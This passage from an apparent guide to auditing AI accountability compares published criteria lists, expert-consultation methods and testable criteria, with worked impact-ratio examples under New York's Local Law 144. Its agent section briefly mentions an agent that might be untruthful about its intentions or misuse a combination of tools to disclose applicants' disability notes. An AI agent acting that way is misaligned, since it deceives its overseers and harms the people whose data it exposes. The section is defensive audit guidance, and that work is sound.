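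Gursoy and Kakadiaris say that suitable methods for assessing insurance and team diversity may not exist yet. They would judge insurance by whether the system has liability cover and how far it extends, but they don't say how much is enough. They define diversity as the representation of demographic groups among the developers, also without a threshold. Risk ratings have to come from independent agencies, so an auditor cannot supply one that no agency has issued. For all three, it seems best to report the facts (for insurance, the insurer, the limit and the exclusions) and give no grade.

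*A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) reviewed 63 publications and found many established metrics for fairness but very little research on a metric for accountability. It describes this as a gap to fill, but the gap may matter less to an auditor, who can easily verify the answer to a question such as "who approved the cut-off score?" without a metric. A bigger danger is that auditors will favour fairness and accuracy because those subjects produce figures.

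### Separating accountability from general quality

Gursoy and Kakadiaris use "accountability" broadly. They adopt Bovens's definition of it as a relation between an actor and a forum, but also use the word for a field that others call AI ethics or responsible AI. Many of their criteria would therefore belong in any good software review.

A simple way to separate the two is to ask whether a criterion helps a forum find out who decided something and why, question the decision, or obtain a consequence. On that test, about 11 of the 56 concern accountability proper:

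- Design transparency (for the model and for the code), model selection, acceptance criteria and operational record keeping help establish who decided what, and on what grounds.
- Public awareness, explainability and the feedback mechanism help people question a decision.
- Human oversight, remedies for harm and insurance help somebody change a decision or make up for it.

The other 45 criteria mostly concern general quality. Label quality, for example, affects how well the model works, and a developer could achieve it without being accountable to anyone. Such criteria can still matter to an accountability audit if they reveal a decision that somebody should explain, such as a manager's decision to launch the tool after reading a report that its labels were poor.

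The benchmark has no criterion requiring the organisation to name who is responsible for the system at each stage or to identify the forum to which it answers. Two other lists partly cover who is responsible at each stage and add some other useful checks.

Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue*, drew on 40 academic studies and 24 other documents, such as government frameworks and company standards. They divide accountability into responsibility, auditability and redressability, and give 11 "process metrics", which are things an organisation should do:

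- Responsibility: roles and responsibilities, a governance committee, a stated tolerance for AI risk, training, and assessment of staff and organisational competence.
- Auditability: records of the data's origins, records of the model's origins, system records and logs, and audits.
- Redressability: incident reporting and response, and built-in redundancy.

The catalogue is especially useful to auditors because it pairs these processes with "resource metrics", such as laws and tools, and "product metrics", the artifacts that the processes should produce. For roles and responsibilities, the artifacts include contracts, procedure manuals and job descriptions. An auditor can turn this list almost directly into a request for documents.

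Most of the metrics are yes-or-no questions, which Xia and colleagues acknowledge may miss much of the complexity. A governance committee that has never met would get the same "yes" as one that has stopped a launch. The catalogue is weakest on consequences. Xia and colleagues define redressability as including compensation, but neither of their two metrics for it requires checking whether an injured person was compensated. Redundancy, such as a spare component that takes over after a failure, keeps a system running but does little for a rejected applicant. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the wider literature.

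The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020) is older and shorter. The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote it so that organisations could assess themselves. More than 350 stakeholders took part in a pilot of an earlier version, according to the document. Accountability is the last of ALTAI's seven requirements and has two parts.

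The two questions on auditability are whether the organisation set up mechanisms such as traceable development and logging, and whether independent third parties can audit the system. The six main questions on risk management cover outside guidance or audits, risk training, an ethics review board, continued monitoring against the list, a way for third parties to report problems, and redress for people harmed. Follow-up questions include whether outside oversight continues after development, and whether the organisation documented conflicts between ethical principles and explained its trade-offs.

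Some of the questions are too loosely worded for an independent audit. An organisation can truthfully answer yes to "Did you consider establishing an AI ethics review board" if it considered one and decided against it. The introduction to the risk management questions calls for protection for whistleblowers, trade unions and others who raise legitimate concerns, but none of the questions covers it. An auditor could add a check that staff can report a problem without retaliation.

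The lists complement each other fairly well:

| Accountability question | Gursoy and Kakadiaris | Xia and colleagues | ALTAI's accountability items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible at each stage? | Only through design records | Roles in contracts, manuals and job descriptions | No question |
| Did anyone record the trade-offs? | Design transparency | Records of decisions and trade-offs | Documented trade-off decisions |
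| Can an outsider check the system? | Operational records | Internal and external audits | Audits by independent third parties |
| Can affected people raise a problem? | Feedback mechanism | Incident reporting open to all stakeholders | Reporting process for third parties |
| What happens after harm? | Remedies, even without negligence | Investigation and corrective action | Redress mechanisms |

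For the hiring tool, an auditor might take the question of responsibility from Xia and colleagues, remedies from Gursoy and Kakadiaris, and independent audits and trade-offs from ALTAI. Some overlap is harmless, but asking for the same evidence under three names wastes time and can make sparse records look thorough.

### General-purpose models and agents

Gursoy and Kakadiaris say their benchmark typically suits supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer, such as past applications marked "hired" or "rejected". It is not very suitable for clustering, in which software groups similar cases without right answers, or for rule-based systems with no underlying data. The benchmark would therefore be a poor fit for the Harris County scale if the scale's points were chosen by hand. Gursoy and Kakadiaris also doubt that every system needs such an extensive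 audit, since decisions in healthcare or criminal justice matter more than product recommendations.

General-purpose models cause other difficulties. Suppose an employer pays for access to a language model and uses it to summarise job applications. The employer usually cannot supply a data dictionary for the training data, because only the developer has that information. Label quality means little for a model that learned mostly from unlabelled text, and comparing actual with intended use is hard when the developer sells the model for almost any purpose. The auditor can still compare the employer's use with the employer's own stated purpose. The auditor can also check feedback, remedies and operational records, because they concern how the employer uses the model.

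The benchmark has larger gaps for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as email, databases and payment systems. None of its 56 criteria directly covers which tools an agent may use, whose authority it acts under, or whether earlier test results still hold after an update. Several lists from 2025 and 2026 include such criteria.

The main source on tool permissions is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents. It recommends giving an agent only the tools and data that its task requires. For example, an agent that schedules interviews needs the recruiters' calendars but not applicants' medical information.

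IMDA also recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as making a payment or sending a message. This improves on the 2022 criterion for human oversight, which may be met if someone can overturn a decision afterwards. An employer can reconsider a rejection, but it cannot unsend an email that disclosed an applicant's disability. IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously watch every agent at scale. It therefore recommends regular audits of whether human approval remains effective, because people come to trust a system that has usually been right.

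Delegated authority is harder to check. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains that software often logs an agent's action as if the user had taken it. Such a log could satisfy the 2022 criterion for record keeping, since it names an operator, but it would mislead an auditor about who acted. As a remedy, the paper describes a credential that identifies both the person who gave the authority and the agent that used it. IMDA adds that organisations should record delegations clearly, and that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

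Agents can also pass tasks to other agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) offers eight questions for reviewers, including whether a sub-agent's authority is written in a form reviewers can read and is narrower than that of the agent that gave it the task. Others cover whether cancelling a task stops actions already in progress, whether a person approving an action can understand the authority they are lending, and whether a user can later contest an action using the audit record.

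Most deployments currently fall short on two of the eight items. One is whether any permission depends on the model being truthful about its own intentions. The other is whether any two tools that are safe separately disclose too much together. For example, a recruitment agent might properly use one tool to read notes about disability adjustments and another to write to line managers. An auditor who approved each tool separately would miss the risk that the agent passes the notes on to the managers.

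Agents are updated often, so an audit should check that the agent in use is the one described in the documents. According to Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the records of each run must at a minimum identify the versions of the model, the tool descriptions and the controls, such as an approval step, and these must match the documented versions. Checking the model alone is not enough, because a change to a tool can also alter what the agent does. In 2023, Xia and colleagues had already included version control for data, models and systems, along with a record of configuration changes, but they did not deal specifically with agents' tools.

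| Gap in the 2022 benchmark | Nearest existing criterion | Check to add |
|---|---|---|
| Tool permissions | Human oversight | The agent can use only the tools and data its task requires |
| Irreversible actions | Human oversight | A person approves the action before the agent takes it |
| Delegated authority | Operational record keeping | The log identifies both the person and the agent |
| Sub-agents | None | Each sub-agent has written authority, narrower than that of the agent above it |
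| Combined tools | Risk to humans | Limits apply to pairs of tools that could together disclose too much |
| Frequent updates | Maintenance plans | Versions in the run records match the documented versions |

These additions are recent, and some are still changing. IMDA published version 1.0 of its framework in January 2026 and version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). The update added practices and case studies on multi-agent systems, third-party agents and people's tendency to over-trust automation, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). An auditor should therefore record which version each criterion comes from. Official documentation standards may lag behind. Zhao notes that a 2026 draft from the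 US National Institute of Standards and Technology covers only datasets and models, and leaves whole systems to future work.

Newer lists also differ in whom they address. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, propose a card of six questions about an agent's records that anyone publishing a paper, benchmark or software framework could complete. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides duties by role. Developers should build the logging tools, deployers should configure and protect the logs, and whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents should keep their records consistent. If an employer's agent left no usable log, this division would help the auditor decide whether to question the employer or the vendor.

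## Consulting experts on the criteria

A list of criteria compiled from the literature reflects what its compilers happened to read and thought important, so most compilers ask other people to check it. An auditor who uses the list should find out how the compilers consulted these people, because "developed in consultation with experts" can describe anything from a two-day meeting whose participants are publicly named to a few emails.

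Compilers of audit criteria try to establish content validity, which is how well the criteria represent the subject they should cover. A set can fail by including criteria that don't matter or by omitting ones that do. For example, a set with ten criteria on a hiring tool's accuracy and none on complaints would have poor content validity for an accountability audit, even if each criterion was clear. There is no complete list of what accountability involves, so compilers have to rely on judgement, usually that of experts.

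### Four ways to ask

| Method | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus group | A small group discusses a draft together | Members can explain their objections and suggest changes on the spot | Senior or confident members can sway the others |
| Delphi study | Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, then answer again | Status counts for less, because nobody knows who holds which view | It is slow, and people drop out between rounds |
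| Expert meeting | Invited specialists debate set topics, and the organisers write up the results | It brings out practical knowledge that nobody has published | The organisers decide what to keep |
| Public comment | An authority publishes questions that anyone may answer | It reaches people whom no organiser would have invited | Respondents choose themselves, so their numbers don't show how common a view is |

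### A focus group and member checking

Gursoy and Kakadiaris consulted a focus group on their benchmark of 56 criteria. They worried that their own reading of the literature might bias it, so they chose a demographically diverse group from academia, industry and government, with expertise in law, public policy and technology. The members already formed the advisory board of the wider research project, so they understood its aims but were less independent of it than outsiders would have been.

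The members received the draft in advance and discussed nine questions. Three were about the overall organisation, the rows and the columns. Four were about whether any criteria were unsuitable, unnecessary, missing or in the wrong place. The last two were whether the members had other comments and whether the chart used to display audit results was effective.

After revising the benchmark, Gursoy and Kakadiaris used member checking, in which researchers take their results back to the participants for correction. They asked each member whether the criteria in each of the matrix's 16 cells were essential, and whether they adequately represented all the relevant and critical concerns for that cell. They discussed the answers with individual members, revised the benchmark again, and concluded that its content validity was justified.

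That conclusion is hard to judge because their account of the method doesn't give the size of the group, the proportion who answered yes, or the criteria that the group added, removed or moved. Five people or 25 may have approved the benchmark, and the insurance criterion may have passed unanimously or by one vote.

Publishing the answers would have solved only part of the problem, because each question covered a whole cell. A member who thought that one of the six criteria for system-level mitigation was not essential had to answer no for the whole cell and explain later. The second question could also miss a concern that did not fit in any cell. This may be why the benchmark still lacks a criterion on the forum, although the focus group had a general opportunity to suggest missing criteria.

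### From an expert meeting to an audit procedure

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, documented its consultation much more fully. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is a framework for auditing AI in government and elsewhere, based partly on an expert meeting held on 9 and 10 September 2020. GAO published the names and jobs of the 23 participants, who came from 20 organisations and included government auditors, professors, Google and IBM staff, and a technologist from the American Civil Liberties Union. GAO asked them which governance factors and criteria auditors should use, what makes public-sector AI hard to audit, what evidence to collect, and how to test for bias.

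GAO also conducted 34 interviews and reviewed 68 publications. It adopted a "key practice" only if at least two independent sources described it as important. It then sent the draft to all participants and incorporated their comments "as appropriate". The framework has four principles (governance, data, performance and monitoring) and 31 key practices, each with questions to consider and audit procedures.

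Anyone can apply the two-source rule, and it stops a single enthusiast from adding a favourite practice. But it is easy to satisfy, since two publications may have taken an idea from the same earlier document. Asking the participants to validate the draft helped catch errors, but it was a weaker test than asking people who had not helped to shape it.

The practice on roles and responsibilities shows how GAO turns a principle into something an auditor can do. The right-hand column applies each step to the hiring tool.

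| Step | GAO's framework | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Governance: set up processes to manage, operate and oversee the system | Someone must control how the employer uses the tool |
| Key practice | Define clear roles, responsibilities and delegated authority | The employer decides who approves the cut-off score and who may suspend the tool |
| Question | How far has the organisation made these roles clear to the people concerned? | Does the head of recruitment know that suspending the tool is part of the job? |
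| Procedure: collect | Organisation charts, board charters, policies | The recruitment department's chart and the policy on automated screening |
| Procedure: review | Do the documents define the roles, and does the structure allow timely correction? | Can the head of recruitment suspend the tool today, or must a committee meet first? |
| Procedure: interview | Do managers and others understand the roles at all levels? | Whom would a recruiter call about a suspicious run of rejections? |

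GAO left some of the experts' advice out of its key practices and procedures. One participant said auditors should collect meeting minutes to confirm that the people on the organisation chart actually meet, but the corresponding procedure doesn't mention them. Participants also named records of appeals as one of four sources of evidence about governance. One said their organisation took five years to resolve disputes, and another reported a seven-year backlog. None of the 31 key practices is specifically about appeals, though these may be the most important part of accountability for a rejected applicant. GAO kept these remarks in an appendix, so auditors can still use them.

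GAO distinguishes points made by one participant from points made by several, but doesn't report how many participants supported each practice or how their comments changed the draft. It states that the framework doesn't set exact criteria or acceptable levels of performance because these depend on how the AI system is used. Its experts agreed that roles should be clear, but left auditors to decide how clear they need to be.

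### Delphi studies with and without agreement

Experts do not always agree, even after several rounds of consultation. In *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023) describe a three-stage Delphi study run by SHERPA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of AI. They asked specialists which ethical and human rights issues were most pressing and which measures should take priority. The panel agreed on some of the main concerns but on little about how to address them. It did not rate legislation or regulation among the most promising measures. Those it rated highest included education, investigative journalism and the exchange of good practice, none of which is specific to AI.

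Stahl and colleagues attribute the lack of clear priorities to the ambiguity of "AI", and suggest that the debate should pay more attention to how technologies and organisations interact. The breadth of the question probably contributed too. They counted anything as an ethical issue if a source described it as one, so they covered subjects as different as privacy and warfare. The result is also little use as a list of audit criteria, because it includes problems an auditor cannot hold an employer responsible for, such as a shortage of investigative journalism. A narrower question, such as whether an audit of a hiring tool should check for recorded reasons, is easier for a panel to answer and would give a more useful result.

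A larger and more recent study found agreement on some narrower questions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 specialists over three rounds in late 2025. Participants rated the severity of risks within their expertise and judged which of seven kinds of actor were vulnerable to each risk and which were responsible for addressing it. They could revise their ratings after seeing others' answers and reasons. For most risks, they assigned the greatest responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

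Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale. This rule is fairly generous, since with a median of four, answers of three and five both count as agreement. Even so, the panel reached consensus only 14% of the time when the median was "moderately vulnerable", compared with 81% when it was "extremely vulnerable". An auditor drawing up criteria could likewise expect experts to agree readily on the obvious ones and split on those where the auditor most needs help. Saeri and colleagues published their data, so readers can examine the splits.

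### Public comment

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, invited public comment on how to make AI accountable. Its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) cited existing federal guidance, such as the voluntary risk management process from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. NTIA asked about audits, assessments and certifications, including what data access they require and how governments could encourage credible ones.

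NTIA received more than 1,400 comments and published its report on AI accountability policy in March 2024. Its recommendations included guidelines for AI audits and, where needed, mandatory independent evaluation of high-risk systems. Because the report makes recommendations to government rather than providing a checklist, an auditor cannot trace a criterion from a comment to the final text. GAO's framework partly allows such tracing.

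The number of comments can also mislead, because a trade association may write one letter for hundreds of companies and a campaign may send hundreds of nearly identical letters. Public comment is better for finding arguments than for measuring support for them. An auditor could run a small version by publishing draft criteria for two weeks, replying to each distinct objection and recording which objections changed the draft.

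### A reporting standard from 2025

STREAM is a standard for what AI developers should disclose about benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Developers publish these results in model reports, which accompany new models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria, including whether a report identifies the exact model version tested and explains which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out. The criteria cover only how well a test is reported, so a developer could meet all of them with an honest report of a bad test.

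The three lead authors each drafted a version of the criteria, building on an earlier checklist, and merged the drafts. They then consulted 23 outside experts from government, civil society, academia and leading AI companies, chosen for their experience with transparency standards, designing these tests, or research on chemical and biological misuse. McCaslin and colleagues adapted or removed criteria that the experts flagged as potentially sensitive. A developer may still withhold hazardous details if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, that provides a statement about them.

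McCaslin and colleagues also had five people score two real model reports with a near-final version, then clarified the wording in response to their feedback. The accounts of the other consultations described so far include no mention of such a trial. McCaslin and colleagues' account of their method omits the number of reviewers from AI companies, the criteria removed because of sensitivity, and how closely the five scorers agreed.

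### Counting the votes on each criterion

An auditor who wants a clearer record can ask the panel to vote on each criterion separately. The industrial psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple way to summarise such votes in 1975, for judging whether the questions in a job test were essential to the job. If *n* of *N* experts call an item essential, its content validity ratio is

(*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

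The ratio is 1 if everyone calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if nobody does.

Suppose an auditor asks 12 experts about criteria for the hiring tool. Ten say it is essential that a named manager approved the cut-off score and recorded the reasons, so the ratio is (10 − 6)/6, or 0.67. Seven say it is essential that the employer has liability insurance for the tool, so the ratio is (7 − 6)/6, or 0.17. Both criteria have majority support, but the second has only one expert more than half.

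A cut-off is meant to separate real agreement from luck. If all 12 experts voted by coin toss, at least seven would vote "essential" about 39% of the time, at least nine about 7% of the time, and at least ten about 2% of the time. With the conventional limit of 5%, a criterion therefore needs at least ten votes. Lawshe's table has the same effect, because it sets a minimum of 0.56 for 12 experts and nine votes give only 0.50. The approval criterion passes and the insurance criterion fails.

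| Experts on the panel | Votes needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 26 | 0.30 |

The table shows that one dissenter can be enough to reject a criterion on a panel of five, while a criterion can pass on a panel of 40 even if 14 members think it inessential. This is because the cut-off tests whether the vote could easily have arisen by chance, not whether the criterion is important. Some criteria can still pass by chance. If 12 experts voted on 56 criteria by tossing coins, about one criterion would pass.

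The ratio also gives every expert equal weight. Suppose the panel consists of eight engineers and managers, two employment lawyers, a union official and a former applicant. The lawyers, the union official and the former applicant all call a criterion on remedies for wrongful rejection essential, but only three of the engineers and managers do. Its ratio is 0.17, the same as for insurance, even though everyone likely to know much about wrongful rejection called it essential. Deleting the criterion without talking to them would be a mistake. If a statute requires the employer to offer a remedy, the criterion stays whatever the panel thinks.

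This example is only an illustration. The consultations above used other methods to settle their criteria. Gursoy and Kakadiaris did ask whether criteria were "essential", but they asked about whole cells and reported no ratio.

### Who is on the panel

A different panel may choose different criteria, and the person who wants the criteria approved usually chooses the panel. GAO found its experts partly through the literature and partly through referrals from people it had interviewed. This is a quick way to find recognised specialists, but they may know one another and share assumptions. Few people in a random sample of the public could judge a criterion on model drift, which is a worse problem than the shared assumptions the sample would avoid. Publishing the experts' names, as GAO did, seems a reasonable compromise because readers can at least see who was left out.

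The experts who respond can also differ from those who were invited. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) describes a Delphi process that began with 60 experts and ran for six rounds, with participation between 46% and 70%. If the panel remained at 60, about 28 people took part in the round with the lowest participation. Experts may drop out because they are busy or because they have given up on changing the result, and the consensus does not show which. Each round's results should therefore include the number of participants.

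Industry influence is harder to judge. AI companies have an incentive to favour criteria they already meet. STREAM's designers consulted companies, tried not to burden them unnecessarily and removed some sensitive criteria. But company staff know which records exist and which disclosures would help an attacker, so criteria written without their advice may be impossible to apply.

Some evidence suggests that the companies did not simply get what they wanted. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven of the 23 criteria in their summary were not met, even partially, by any report. These included giving an example test question and explaining what evidence would have changed the developer's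 conclusion. A standard written to make current practice look good would hardly have included them. But this evidence does not cover the criteria that McCaslin and colleagues removed, and a list of those with the reasons would have been more reassuring.

Groups other than developers also have an interest in what the criteria require. Two of STREAM's authors work at SecureBio, which created one of the benchmarks that developers report on, and accountancy firms that sell audits may like criteria that require more audits. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of their panellists may work for organisations with a stake in AI policy, and argue that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them in aggregate limits any individual's influence. It probably does, but it doesn't remove the panellists' interests, and if all the company employees voted the same way, the aggregate would hide it.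 Reporting the votes by sector would reveal the pattern without naming anyone.

The people an AI system affects are often missing from the panel. GAO's published list of participants consists of officials, academics, company staff and people from nonprofits, although GAO describes them as bringing the perspectives of users and affected individuals, among others. Saeri and colleagues' panel, which judged users and the affected public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, was made up of experts. Advocates can speak for affected people to some extent. The American Civil Liberties Union's technologist, for example, may know more about discrimination law than most rejected applicants, but perhaps less about the experience of trying to find out why an application failed.

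Affected people should have a say in decisions about notices, explanations, complaints and remedies because they have direct experience of them. The usual objection, that they cannot assess technical criteria, is a good reason only for not asking them about matters such as data dictionaries. Consulting them isn't a complete solution, since accountability dropped off the list in Sewandono's mock audit. For the hiring tool, an auditor might ask specialists about logs and model versions, ask former applicants about the complaints process, and prevent either group from voting down the other's criteria.

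### Agreement and validity

Even a well-chosen panel can agree on a bad criterion, or agree so readily that its approval is uninformative. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) derived 43 requirements for auditing robustness, which is how well a system copes when its inputs or conditions change. They asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings, and the researchers classed 41 requirements as strongly supported and the other two as supported. The panel was large for the field, since two comparable studies that they list consulted 12 and 21 people.

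But ratings that support every criterion do not help an auditor with time for only 15 checks decide which to make. Respondents can easily agree that another safeguard would be good, so asking them to choose between criteria, or to say which they would drop first, would probably have been more informative. The 586 written comments seem to have changed the list more than the ratings did. They led Owotogbe and colleagues to refine the requirements and add a 44th, on components supplied by other organisations. No practitioner had rated the new requirement, because it came out of the survey itself.

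Owotogbe and colleagues say that their survey measured perceived relevance and practical applicability, and that nobody has yet tested how well the requirements work in real audits. A panel can only report what its members believe. If they have all read the same literature, they may share its gaps, such as the scarcity of work on forums and sanctions that Nguyen and colleagues found.

Experts can also interpret the same question differently, and their average ratings may not show it. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to rate risks to the welfare of AI systems on a scale designed for harm to humans. Written comments showed that some experts were thinking of harm to AI systems and others of harm to people, so the study left these ratings out of its main charts. A panel voting on whether "meaningful human oversight" is essential could have the same problem if its members understand the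 phrase differently.

Defenders of expert consultation can fairly reply that content validity is meant as an early check, not as proof that an audit works. It is like asking several doctors whether a questionnaire about heart disease leaves out chest pain. Consultation is cheap and catches obvious omissions, and when a field is new there is often no better evidence. In a Delphi study, participants also see one another's reasons and can correct misreadings before the next round. On this view, it is a mistake to stop once the panel has approved the list.

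The next step is to try the criteria on real evidence. When Reed and colleagues applied STREAM, two analysts independently scored most of the evaluations and wrote down their reasons. All three authors discussed the disagreements and settled a few by majority vote, before inviting the companies to object. Although they had a detailed scoring guide and had helped to write the standard, they found that some subjective judgement was unavoidable and that reasonable observers could differ. An auditor of the hiring tool can run a similar trial in a day by giving two colleagues the same draft criteria and the same 20 rejection files. If the two disagree on six of the files about whether the employer recorded a reason, the criterion needs rewriting, even if all 12 experts called it essential.

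## Rewriting a duty as a criterion an auditor can test

When two auditors disagree about whether an employer "recorded a reason", they have usually read the same file but interpreted the wording differently. One accepts a code such as "R4", while the other expects a sentence. Laws and company policies contain many such ambiguities, and some frameworks, including GAO's, deliberately leave the exact criteria to the auditor. The auditor therefore has to draft precise criteria before collecting evidence.

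### From "there is human oversight" to a criterion

A testable criterion specifies an actor, an object, a condition, the acceptable evidence and a decision rule. The statement "There is human oversight", which is common in AI policies, specifies none of these.

| Part | Question | Answer for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who must act? | A recruiter with the power to overturn the tool's recommendation |
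| Object | On what? | Every application that the employer rejected on the tool's recommendation in 2026 |
| Condition | What must be true, and by when? | The recruiter opened the application and recorded a decision before the employer sent the rejection |
| Evidence | What will the auditor examine, and who selects it? | Permission settings, the review log and the log of outgoing notices, for 60 rejections that the auditor draws at random |
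| Decision rule | Which results meet the criterion? | All 60 reviews came before the notice, and a test account with a recruiter's permissions can overturn a recommendation |

Leaving out any part gives the employer an easy way to comply. Without an actor, the employer could point to the vendor's staff. Without an object, a yearly meeting about the tool would count as oversight. If the condition had no deadline, recruiters could review applications after rejecting them. If the criterion didn't specify the evidence, the employer could submit its policy document. Without a decision rule, two auditors who both found three missing reviews could reach opposite conclusions.

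The sample size also needs a reason. If recruiters had skipped 5% of the reviews, a random sample of 60 would include none of the skipped ones about 5% of the time, and a sample of 20 about 36% of the time. An auditor who thinks it harsh to fail an employer for one missing review could allow one exception, but would then need a sample of about 93, rather than 60, for the same confidence.

Even a perfect result would show only that recruiters opened the applications and could have changed the outcome. It wouldn't show that anyone was in charge of the tool. For that, an auditor can adapt three criteria that Lam and colleagues wrote for the risk of discrimination: the organisation has an accountable party, it has clearly defined that party's duties, and the party has carried them out. For the hiring tool, they might become:

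- The employer appointed the head of recruitment in writing as accountable for the tool before its first use in 2026.
- The head of recruitment could suspend the tool without anyone else's consent, according to both the written delegation and the software's permissions.
- In each quarter of 2026, the head of recruitment reviewed how often recruiters overturned recommendations, and recorded what to change or why to change nothing.

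An auditor who suspects that recruiters approve whatever the tool recommends can test this. With the employer's agreement, the auditor adds 20 fictional applications from well-qualified people, sets the tool to recommend rejecting them, and counts how many of those recommendations the recruiters overrule. No standard sets a pass mark, so the auditor should choose one in advance and explain the choice.

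### A criterion audit for New York's hiring law

Lam and colleagues call an audit against a published list of such conditions a "criterion audit". They worked out a full list for New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which regulates automated tools for hiring and promotion. All six authors work for BABL AI, which sells these audits. Their criteria therefore draw on practical experience, but the authors acknowledge that they also have a commercial interest in wider use of audits.

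The law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars an employer from screening candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit of the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and, at least ten business days before using the tool, notify candidates who live in the city. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

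Lam and colleagues' list has 14 criteria, divided into 38 sub-criteria. "Disparate impact" means that a practice affects one group worse than another, whether or not anyone intended it.

| Group | Criteria | What the auditee has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact analysis | 8 | What the tool is, which data and demographic groups the analysis covers, what counts as selection, how the rates compare, and whether the differences are statistically significant |
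| Governance | 3 | An accountable party exists, its duties are clear, and it has carried them out |
| Risk assessment | 3 | The auditee has completed an assessment that identifies and properly evaluates the risks of bias |

Most sub-criteria begin "Evidence shall show" because Lam and colleagues wrote them for indirect verification. They argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may be too close to their own work to judge it impartially. But New York City's legal definition of a bias audit includes a test of the tool, so an auditor there would be wise to recalculate the figures as well.

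The sub-criteria on the analysis are meant to reveal choices that the result alone would not show. One requires the auditee to disclose every setting that users can change, whether each affects who is selected, and why its default value is appropriate. For the hiring tool, these settings would include the cut-off score. Another requires the auditee to justify what it counts as a positive outcome, since counting interviews may produce different ratios from counting job offers.

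The law explicitly requires only the disparate impact analysis. Lam and colleagues added governance and risk assessment because they doubt that an auditor can trust the analysis without knowing how the organisation controls bias and decides which harms matter. Their example is a tool that displays candidates over several pages. If recruiters mostly contact people on the first page, a risk assessment should identify this and the analysis should account for it, because an auditor who checked only the arithmetic might otherwise approve a ratio based on the wrong outcome.

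This is a good reason to examine governance, but it doesn't make governance a legal duty. Under Local Law 144, a bias audit is "not limited to" testing for disparate impact, so it can cover more, but an employer with no accountable party has not broken that law. An auditor who uses all 14 criteria should report the results on the legal minimum separately from the rest. Otherwise, an employer that obeyed the law may appear to have violated it.

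G.B.2 is the most useful governance sub-criterion for an accountability audit. It requires evidence that the accountable party has influence over changes to the product. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on banks' models has a similar idea, "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can bring about changes. An ethics committee whose charter lets it "advise on fairness" would meet the requirement to have a committee but would probably fail G.B.2. To test this, an auditor could look for a change that the committee requested and check the release history to see whether the developers made it. If the developers released the tool unchanged the next day and nobody gave the committee a reason, the committee had no influence in practice. If the committee never requested a change, the auditor would have to rely on its written powers and on interviews with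 the developers.

Some of the other sub-criteria are weaker. The duties need only have been carried out before the audit began, so a single meeting the week before could be enough. Twelve of the 38 sub-criteria require the auditee to give a justification, and another requires an assessment done "in a sufficiently rigorous manner". Lam and colleagues rely on trained auditors to judge these answers, but admit that little such training exists.

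### Working the impact ratio

The main measure in a New York bias audit is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose the hiring tool selects 120 of 300 men and 45 of 150 women for interview. The rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75.

A ratio of 0.75 falls below the "four-fifths rule", a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law that treats a ratio under 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The ratio does not show whether the difference could easily have arisen by chance. For that, Lam and colleagues require a z-test for samples of 30 or more, and Fisher's exact test for smaller ones. The z-test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error:

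z = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the overall selection rate, which is 165 of 450, or 36.7%. The standard error is 4.8 percentage points, so z is 10/4.8, or about 2.08. This is above 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level.

A smaller employer might select 40 of 100 men and 15 of 50 women. The rates and the ratio are the same, but the standard error rises to 8.3 points and z falls to about 1.20. If the tool's true selection rates for men and women were equal, a difference at least this large would still occur about 23% of the time. A sample this small could easily miss real discrimination, so the result does not clear the employer.

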